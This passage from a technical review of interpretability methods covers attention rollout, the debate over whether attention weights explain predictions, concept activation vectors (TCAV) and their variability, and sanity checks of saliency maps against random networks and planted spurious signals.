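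A = ½W + ½I, and rollout = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

For example, a two-layer network might have two positions, with position 1 attending only to itself in the second layer. The last map then shows nothing coming from position 2. In the first layer, however, position 1 has a weight of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on position 2. Averaging that row with the identity gives 0.6 and 0.4, so rollout assigns 40 percent of position 1's final vector to the second input token.

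Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer, and compared that ranking with the rankings from attention. For the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. It was 0.70 for attention flow, a related method that treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could pass from each word to the output.

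The improvement did not carry over to every network. Abnar and Zuidema compared the rankings with gradients on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They also warn that in generative models both rollout and flow favour early tokens, because more positions can draw on them. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that raw attention was the only other relevance method Abnar and Zuidema tested. It proposes adding gradients to produce a separate map for each class, which raw attention and rollout cannot do. With either of those methods, the map for an X-ray is the same whether the assessor asks about pneumonia or a fracture.

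Rollout also leaves out much of the network, including the value vectors, the normalization steps and the feed-forward layers that follow each attention step, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. It also assumes an equal split between W and I without measuring the split in the network at hand. Biccari and colleagues define a coefficient κ as half the largest total difference between any two rows of the rollout matrix, and prove that when κ is small, all rows are close to the same average row. If κ is 0.05, no row differs from the average by more than 0.1 in total. In their transformers, which predict a person's age from blood measurements, κ fell with depth. The rollout map of a deep network may therefore show nearly the same pattern for every position, which is not evidence that the network has learned anything. They recommend rollout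 as a diagnostic of how attention spreads, not as an explanation of the output.

### The "attention is not explanation" debate

The best-known tests of attention as an explanation predate most of these refinements. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied classifiers and question-answering systems with a recurrent encoder, which reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the resulting vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. They argued that if the weights explained the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

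For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention, by gradients, and by the effect of deleting each word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. For movie reviews it was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about 69 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably better on almost every dataset. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple one that handles each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

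For the second test, they kept everything in the trained network fixed except the attention weights. They shuffled these weights 100 times per text, and the prediction often barely changed. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network's score was 0.01 (strongly negative) in both cases. There were exceptions, such as a network that inferred diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. Changing its attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in a summary are nearly decisive.

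Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as ground truth for importance, and they acknowledged that many irrelevant words could lower τ. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided that difficulty by testing the weights directly. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. Yet in networks that attend over sentences, typically ten or fewer per text, more than four fifths of decisions stayed the same whichever weight was removed.

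They then removed weights in ranked order until the decision flipped. A good importance ranking should need few removals. In 10 of 16 networks with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the test texts. In networks without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Both papers found that attention is more informative when each vector still stands for one word, which is consistent with the problem of mixing across layers.

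Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to how Jain and Wallace produced their alternative attention weights. A network computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace instead overwrote the network's weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any network would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one possible.

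Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. On one news dataset, fixing all weights to be equal lowered the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the weights would be expected to have little effect on such a task. For diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained networks from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies between training runs. It varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative attention weights found by Jain and Wallace less surprising.

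Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter successfully trained complete networks to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. On movie reviews, one such network had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, though its attention weights differed from the original ones by 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.69. But these adversarial weights were less useful in a simpler network that sees each word in isolation and must use the weights it is given. On the movie reviews, the simpler network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. On the anemia dataset, however, it scored 0.931 with the original weights and 0.932 with the adversarial ones.

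This shows that learned attention weights contain information about which words matter for a task, but not that a particular prediction depended on the words with the largest weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the correlation tests as convincing. They also confirm that networks with very different attention can make nearly the same predictions, and say this should make anyone cautious who wants a single faithful explanation from attention, meaning one that describes what produced the output. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations, which make sense to a person but may not be faithful.

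That concession matters more than the defence to someone judging a network, because a developer could train a network that relies on the hospital tag but whose attention maps highlight the lungs. A map that highlights the lungs is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on them, especially when the map comes from the developer.

### Tests on language models

All three papers concerned text systems with one or two attention layers. Language models have many more layers, and their attention works between all positions, so the results may not transfer. In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya reported an experiment on four generative models to find out whether function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) help a model use earlier text because of the attention they receive. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer. At the highest setting,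 the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose by 16 to 24 percent, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These percentages are relative to the original weight at those positions, so the share of all attention that moved was much smaller.

The models did not use the earlier text better as a result. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at short distances but got slightly worse at long ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, though with only two random seeds. But inserting new commas at likely clause boundaries hurt predictions less than inserting random words did. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter for what the model computes at their positions, not for how much attention they get. Position may explain part of the difference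 between commas and random words, because the random words were inserted at random places.

The experiment provides stronger evidence than a correlation because it included a check that the attention weights had moved before behaviour was examined. But this check covered only a distance of five tokens, while most of the null results concern longer distances. All the models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. The intervention was also crude, since it pushed every head equally. The results show that more attention to function tokens doesn't help, but they don't show that attention has no effect. In OPT, the results at some distances did change significantly.

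Dangal and Shakya also argue that the decline of attention with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their own results make this doubtful. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 92 percent in GPT-2, 90 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82 percent in OPT-1.3B. The models ranked the correct name above three distractors in 10, 58.5 and 84 percent of trials, respectively. The model that kept the most attention retrieved best, as expected if attention mattered. However, GPT-2's poor retrieval may also be due to its size, which is about a tenth that of the others.

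An assessor most needs to know whether an attention map looks different when a model fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested this with instructions not to say a certain word. When the model was otherwise very likely to say the word, the average attention weight on its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. These are averages over all heads and layers, so a single head might still distinguish the cases, but the usual summary map would not have revealed the failures.

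Models that handle images as well as text can fail even when the attention map looks right. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked such models to describe the differences between two nearly identical pictures. In some failures, the model gave almost no attention to the region that had changed and apparently guessed. In others, the map highlighted the correct region, but the text described the wrong change. The paper illustrates these patterns with individual cases and does not report how often each occurs. Its scores for the models' answers show a similar gap, with GLM-4.5V detecting a difference in 92.5 percent of cases but scoring only 58.3 percent on whether its reasoning matched the visual evidence.

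### What a map can support

Suppose a hospital uses a transformer to read X-rays, with a summary position whose final vector determines the pneumonia score. An assessor sees a map in which this position attends strongly to the corner with the metal token. Different claims about the corner need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| In this head, the summary position gives the corner 60 percent of its weight | The map |
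| In this head, the corner contributes the longest vector | A norm-weighted map |
| The corner raised the pneumonia score of this image | Cover the corner, run the network again, and compare with covering other patches of the same size |
| The score depends on this head's attention to the corner | Change those weights, confirm that they moved, and check whether the score follows |
| The network will do worse where the tag and the disease are unrelated | Test it on images from such a site |

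A map can also rule out some influences between words. If a generative model cannot attend to later positions, a later word cannot have affected an earlier activation. But a word with a small attention weight may still have an effect, because the weight can multiply a vector with a large norm, and information may travel through another head or layer.

Covering parts of the input is the simplest intervention, but comparing maps this way takes care. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a common test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and measures how much the output changes. A map with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 keeps an average of 1.8 words out of three, while one with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.36 keeps only 1.26. The first map may do better just because the model receives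 more of the text. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising the scores to a power that makes the averages equal. Squaring the first map's scores gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which also sum to 1.26.

After covering part of the input, an assessor can either let the network recalculate its attention or freeze the attention weights at their original values. If the network recalculates, the result includes any shift of attention to other parts of the input. With the weights frozen, the result mainly reflects the content that the covered part supplied. For the X-ray network, recalculating is closer to what would happen if a technician left the metal token off the image. Freezing is better for checking whether the content of the corner patch reached the score along the routes in the original map.

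## Testing a named concept with activation vectors

Covering part of an image shows whether a network needs that region, but many concepts, such as scarring or a striped texture, have no fixed place or outline. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which lets an assessor test such a concept by supplying example images of it. TCAV uses a linear probe to find a direction for the concept in a layer's activations, then uses the gradient to check whether the class score rises in that direction. A TCAV score can therefore show more about whether the network uses the concept than a probe's accuracy can, provided that the direction represents the concept.

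### From example images to a score

The assessor collects a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images. The concept need not be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 images per concept, which they found with a search engine. The assessor runs both sets through the frozen network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector v of length one that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept examples.

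Now take an input x from the class of interest, such as a picture of a zebra. Let h be its activation at the chosen layer, and let g(h) be the raw class score that the rest of the network computes from h. The input's sensitivity to the concept is

S(x) = ∇g(h) · v

The gradient ∇g(h) lists how fast the class score changes as each number in h increases, so S(x) is the rate of change when the activation moves along v. If v is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), S(x) is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. Moving the activation by 0.01 along v would raise the class score by about 0.0028. For a second picture with a gradient of (0.1, −0.4), S(x) is −0.16, and the same move would lower the score. The assessor repeats this for every input of the class and calculates

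TCAV score = inputs of the class with S(x) > 0 / all inputs of the class

If 85 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.85. A score near 1 means the direction usually favours the class, a score near 0 means it usually counts against the class, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. The score depends only on the sign of each effect, not its size, so 100 tiny positive effects and 100 large ones both give 1.0.

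Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the mean score with that of CAVs trained only on random images. This is safer because that baseline may not be exactly 0.5.

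A concept can pass the test with a weak effect or by chance. If the scores of individual runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, a mean of 0.53 over 500 runs is 3.4 standard errors above 0.5. That is highly significant, even though a small step along the concept vector raises the class score in barely more than half of the images. An assessor who tries 20 concepts in five layers runs 100 tests, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about five would pass by chance.

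The assessor can also replace the random images with images of related concepts, which produces a relative CAV. For example, a CAV that separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones tests whether stripes in particular matter, rather than texture in general.

### Zebras, captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers. Stripes scored as important for zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Dots also scored high for zebras in one layer, but their CAVs failed the significance test there. Among the CAVs that passed, stripes were always the most important texture. The concept "female" also scored as highly relevant to the class "apron". Most of these results matched what people already expected, so they are weak evidence that TCAV gives the right answer when expectations are wrong.

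A caption experiment by Kim and colleagues provides better evidence. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on data with different rates of wrong captions. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy, which showed how much each network relied on the picture. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks, and so did the picture's TCAV score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV score rose with it. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps from two of the networks identified the more important concept 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. However, most concepts in medical images are harder to tell apart than captions and pictures.

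The medical example was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the signs that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant sign scored low. For level 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe stage also scored fairly high. This fits the network's tendency to grade level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. Here TCAV suggested a cause for an error that was already visible in the grades. Using it to find a defect that nobody suspected is harder, because someone has to name the concept first.

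### Steady vectors and unsteady scores

Each run draws different random images, so it produces a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) note in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that, under mild assumptions and with the concept images held fixed, the variance of the CAV falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Since S(x) is a dot product with the CAV, its variance falls at the same rate. Their experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-text models agreed with the theory.

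The variance of the TCAV score, however, stayed roughly constant in most settings as N grew, or fell at first and then levelled off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this largely to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose an image's sensitivity varies around exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 when N is 30. When N is 3,000, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.01, but the sensitivity is still positive in half of the runs, and the score depends only on the sign.

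Suppose a class has 100 images, 40 with a clearly positive sensitivity and 60 with one near zero. All 100 sensitivities in a run use the same CAV, so the 60 may change sign together from one run to the next. The score is then 1.0 in some runs and 0.4 in others. If both outcomes are equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.3. If the 60 changed sign independently, most of the changes would cancel and the standard deviation would be about 0.04. Counting each of the 60 as one half gives a score of (40 + 30) / 100 = 0.7 in every run.

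Few sensitivities are exactly zero in practice. If an image's true sensitivity is slightly positive, an assessor can determine its sign with enough random images, but this may take far more images than they can use.

### Averaging many runs or smoothing the vote

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting a fixed number of random images across many runs of modest size and averaging the scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of independent runs. In the example, averaging 25 runs would give a score near 0.7 and reduce the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.06.

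For someone who needs the vector itself, for example to remove a bias from a network, they instead recommend putting all the random images into one run and calculating the CAV as the mean activation of the concept images minus the mean activation of the random images. In their comparison on tabular data, this difference of means gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computation.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue against splitting the budget even for scores, because smaller runs produce noisier CAVs, which get more signs wrong. For example, if an image's true sensitivity is one standard deviation above zero with the full budget, a single CAV gives it a positive vote with probability 0.84. Splitting the budget into four runs doubles the standard deviation in each run, so the sensitivity is only half a standard deviation above zero and the probability drops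 to 0.69. The average of the four votes has a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 0.37 for the single full-budget vote, but its expected value is closer to the neutral value of 0.5.

Their method trains one CAV on all the images and replaces the yes-or-no vote of each input with

vote(x) = Φ(κ S(x) / τ(x))

where τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) across redraws of the CAV, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and κ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. A sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5. With κ = 1, a sensitivity three standard deviations above zero counts as 0.999. The class score is the average vote, and a very large κ gives the ordinary TCAV score.

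Schnoor and colleagues propose two values of κ. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, given the measured sensitivity and no prior reason to expect either sign. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected score equals the average over s runs, and under their assumptions its variance is never larger. For the four runs above, this second κ is 0.58 and the expected vote is again 0.69.

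The experiment used photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the CAV in each setting. The version that matches averaging had the lowest variance and ordinary TCAV had the highest. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so smoothing mainly affects how stable a score is and how to interpret it.

The mathematical case for the smooth vote is strong, but it assumes that sensitivities are normally distributed across redraws and that their variance is known. In practice, an assessor has to estimate that variance from the available images. Averaging needs no such estimate, is already part of the original TCAV software, and is good enough when there are plenty of random images. The smooth vote is more attractive when examples are scarce or when the assessor wants to know which inputs are uncertain.

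Both methods also leave out information. A score of 0.7 may come from 40 clear positives and 60 neutral inputs, or from 70 clear positives and 30 clear negatives. A histogram of S(x) divided by τ(x) distinguishes these cases. Averaging over new random images does not account for variation in the concept images. This gap is serious because small changes to the concept images can shift scores substantially (*ICON decomposition*, 2026).

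### Whether the vector stands for its name

A stable score can still measure something other than the named concept. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that a set of examples does not fully determine what a concept means. Thirty pictures of striped objects may also share strong contrast or woven fabric, and the classifier can use any feature that separates them from the random pictures.

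Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed that a CAV can often detect a concept without being trained on any images of it. For "horse", one of 148 concepts they tested, they trained an ordinary CAV and collected 50 images without horses that it had misclassified as horse images. They then trained a second CAV to separate these from other images without horses. Across all the concepts, the second CAVs averaged 74 percent accuracy at detecting the real concept, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary ones. The average cosine similarity between a concept's two CAVs was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By comparison, the similarity between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44.

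Some of the shared features may belong to the concept. For example, an image that fools a horse classifier may show a cow's legs. Even so, high accuracy does not show that a CAV represents the concept it is named after. Looking at what the CAV responds to is more informative. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mapped the image regions that contributed most and found that CAVs for "building" often relied on an upper corner, possibly to detect the sky. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the three most similar showed pinstripes.

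Concepts that occur together are especially hard to separate. Nicolson and colleagues generated images of colored shapes to control which properties went together. In one version of the data, triangles were the only red shapes. They trained a network on this version and tested the class "striped triangles", for which color is irrelevant. Red still scored high. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it probably did not rely on red. More likely, red scored high because the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions. When color and shape were unrelated in the data, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers.

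A hospital CAV for the pneumonia network would have the same problem. It would also partly separate sick patients from well ones, so a high TCAV score for pneumonia could simply reflect the disease. Schnoor and colleagues faced a similar problem because some attributes are more common in certain bird species. For one of their reference vectors, they compared birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaged the differences. An assessor could likewise subtract the mean NIH activation from the mean Mount Sinai activation, separately for patients with and without pneumonia, and average the two vectors. This balances the disease but not other differences between the hospitals, such as the patients' age. Smoothing the votes does not correct for any of these differences.

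### The choice of example images

The source of the concept images can change the vector almost completely. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained CAVs for the same 32 concepts on two public image collections, using the same network. The CAVs detected their concepts well within each collection, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space also have a similarity near zero, so by this measure the pairs were barely related. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect this is because the collections contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of the images in one and 0.5 percent in the other. They recommend using concept images that resemble the network's training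 data.

The choice of images without the concept also affects a CAV's accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested 12 medical concepts that experts had labelled. CAVs trained against random skin images were only 50 to 65 percent accurate. Using images in which the experts had marked the concept as absent raised the accuracy to between 60 and 75 percent. The concept scores looked convincing, since many were consistent across layers and irregular structures scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

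The vectors themselves were evidence against this interpretation. The CAV for regular blood vessels was more similar to the CAV for irregular blood vessels than to any other, probably because the two had the same negative images. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, although an assessor who had looked only at the scores would probably have accepted them.

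### Layers and positions

A CAV is specific to one layer, and results for the same concept may differ in other layers. Nicolson and colleagues proved that two CAVs in different layers can have exactly the same effect on the network only if the computation between the layers has a special form, which is unlikely in a trained network. In their synthetic data, the concept "cross" counted in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although the CAVs for shapes were more than 93 percent accurate in every layer.

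To measure how often this happens, they calculated

consistency = |2p − 1|

where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the random baseline. If three of four layers are above it, the consistency is 0.5, and if two are, it is 0. The average was 0.84 on the synthetic data and 0.87 for a standard classifier of photographs. Complete disagreement was rare, at 5.5 and 2.1 percent of the concept-class pairs. But 23 and 14 percent of the pairs had a consistency of 0.5 or less, so an assessor who tests a single layer runs a real risk of reporting a result that other layers would contradict.

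An earlier layer is sometimes a safer choice than a later one. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that moving activations towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70 percent of the time, but in several late layers the effect on dog breeds did not stand out. They attribute this to poor agreement between the CAV and the concept in those layers, rather than to a lack of information about dogs.

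A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, keep a grid of positions in most layers, and an ordinary CAV has separate weights for each position. If all the example images have stripes on the left, the CAV may stand for "stripes on the left". To check this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the CAV's weights back into the grid and map their size at each position. An even map suggests that position does not matter. An uneven map may be appropriate for some concepts, such as the metal token in the pneumonia data, where large weights in the corner would be a good sign.

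If a concept's position should not matter, the assessor can flip the example images at random or use a CAV with the same weights at every position. Nicolson and colleagues tried random flips for the concept of dark borders, a possible spurious signal in the melanoma images. The CAVs became more accurate, but their maps remained uneven.

### Concepts that are too hard or too numerous

Explaining a network's "bathroom" prediction by concepts such as toilet and shower assumes that the network can detect those objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for concepts and scenes on a pretrained network's features. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is high when true examples rank first, and adjusted the scores to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median was 7.6 percent for concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes they were supposed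 to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 percent. A different concept-based method explained it mainly by five objects, which all scored lower, from 39.9 percent for "toilet" to 9.6 percent for "screen door". If a network can hardly detect screen doors, it is unlikely to use them to recognize bathrooms, and the link is probably just a correlation.

Low accuracy may also mean that the layer encodes the concept in a way no flat boundary can capture. For example, the concept's activations may form two clusters with all the others in between. Concept activation regions, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced in 2022, handle such cases by using a classifier with a curved boundary, so a region, rather than a direction, represents the concept. In tests by Wenkmann and Garreau, the computing time for regions grew with the square of the number of random images, while the time for CAVs grew in proportion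 to that number. Regions became more stable with more images at about the same rate as CAVs. A curved boundary does not solve the problem of correlated concepts, and its flexibility may make accidental features easier to fit.

People also recognize concepts less reliably when there are more of them to check. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to mark which concepts appeared in a picture and then predict which of four classes the network had chosen. With 8 concepts, participants recognized 71.7 percent of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per picture. With 32 concepts, they recognized 56.8 percent and took 46 seconds. Their predictions were right 63 to 65 percent of the time with concepts, barely better than the 60 percent for people who saw only example images from each class.

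In the same study, 82 percent of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent chose 64. The recommended limit of 32 concepts rests largely on this preference. Recognition had already dropped to 61.0 percent with 16 concepts, so a shorter list is better if people must find the concepts themselves. Developers looking for a fault may accept a longer list.

### Running the test

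An assessor who wants to test one concept could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the concept, the class, the layers and the expected sign before calculating any scores.
2. Collect concept images that resemble the network's training data, with varied positions and backgrounds. Choose negative images that differ from them in the concept and as little else as possible.
3. Train a CAV in each layer and measure its accuracy on held-out images. Compare its direction with the CAVs of related and opposite concepts, and look at the images and regions to which it responds most.
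4. Calculate the score over many runs, redrawing both the concept images and the negative images. Do the same for CAVs trained on random images, and correct the significance threshold for the number of tests.
5. Report the mean score, its spread and the share of inputs with a sensitivity near zero, for every layer tested.
6. Add the concept to some inputs or remove it from others, run the network again, and check whether the class score moves in the direction that the test predicts.

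The last step provides the most important evidence on whether the network uses the concept, because it does not depend on the CAV. For the hospital tag, this step could involve pasting a Mount Sinai token onto NIH images, although an unchanged score would rule out only the token as an influence.

Several results should make an assessor suspicious:

| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The score swings between runs although the CAV hardly changes | Many inputs have a sensitivity near zero |
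| Random CAVs score about as far from 0.5 as the concept does | The test has found no effect of the concept |
| A concept that is irrelevant to the class scores high | Its CAV overlaps with that of a relevant concept |
| Opposite concepts have similar CAVs | They have the same negative images |
| New concept images give a very different CAV | The CAV reflects the make-up of the image collection |
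| Accurate CAVs in two layers give opposite answers | They capture different aspects of the concept |
| The CAV's largest weights are in one unexpected part of the image | The concept images have the same layout or background |

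## Checking an explanation against random networks and planted defects

Control tasks for probes and random CAVs for TCAV both show what a method returns when there is nothing to find. An assessor can test any explanation method in the same way, by running it on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and checking whether the result still looks convincing. The assessor can also plant a known defect in a network and check whether the explanation reveals it.

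### Maps that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, from the output to the input. After each step they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change.

The simplest map, which shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, changed when the network's weights were randomized. So did the map from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed this check because it gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed.

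Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image, and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. After several layers had random weights, people could still make out the bird in the map. But the signs of the values were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The bird remained visible because the sum is multiplied by the image difference, which doesn't depend on the weights. With a black baseline, for example, a black pixel always scores zero.

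In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95 percent of them. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients still showed the outline of the digit, and guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. An analyst could easily have mistaken these maps for real explanations. The maps from the failing methods also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. The edges in a chest X-ray include the outlines of the lungs, so a doctor might find such a map reasonable.

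The results of these tests depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. Failing on one dataset therefore doesn't mean a method will fail on all of them. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

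### Testing against many random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper collects reports of saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods producing similar false findings on random neural networks.

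It proposes a significance test. The assessor makes B copies of the network with random weights, applies the whole method to each copy, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough to get below the usual 5 percent threshold.

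The paper applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each:

- **Sentiment of film reviews.** Probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat random guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks.
- **Part of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.
- **Location of places, predicted from their names.** In a small language model, a probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation. After random layers had processed those vectors, the figure fell to about 38 percent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

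A trained network that fails this test may still contain the information, because random layers pass on much of what is in the word vectors. It therefore matters which weights are randomized. Randomizing all of them tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the word vectors and randomizing the rest tests whether the later layers added anything.

### When several explanations fit

Even when an explanation passes a comparison with random networks, other explanations may be possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many common questions about networks are non-identifiable, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well.

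Its example is a tiny network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests an explanation by setting every unit outside it to 0. "The network works through A" passes, because A alone gives the right output. "The network works through B" passes for the same reason, and so does "the network works through both." Preferring the simplest explanation leaves a tie between A and B. Setting the units directly does settle the matter:

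| | Ordinary output | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation: A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation: B only | X | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation: both | X | 1 | 1 |

The pneumonia network could have the same kind of redundancy, since many parts of an image identify the hospital. Covering only the token might therefore leave the score unchanged.

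The paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, instead of picking one. It gives two reasons why several may fit. For probes and saliency maps, the data usually leave too many candidate explanations, and restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can help. For experiments that switch off parts of a network, the usual cause is redundant routes, and the remedy is to use a wider range of interventions. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the routes.

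### Planting a tag, a stripe or a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted defects to test whether explanations reveal them. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to recognize ten breeds of dog. In each case they added a spurious signal (a hospital's text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

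Adebayo and colleagues confirmed each defect with a spurious score. To compute it, they took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and measured the share that the network then assigned to that class. If 90 of 100 images switch, the score is 0.90. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

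They then compared the explanations of spurious and normal networks in three ways:

- **Known signal.** How closely does the spurious network's explanation of a marked image match an ideal one that highlights only the signal? A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal.** On images without the signal, how similar are the explanations of the spurious and normal networks? A high value is bad, because the explanation gives no hint of the defect.
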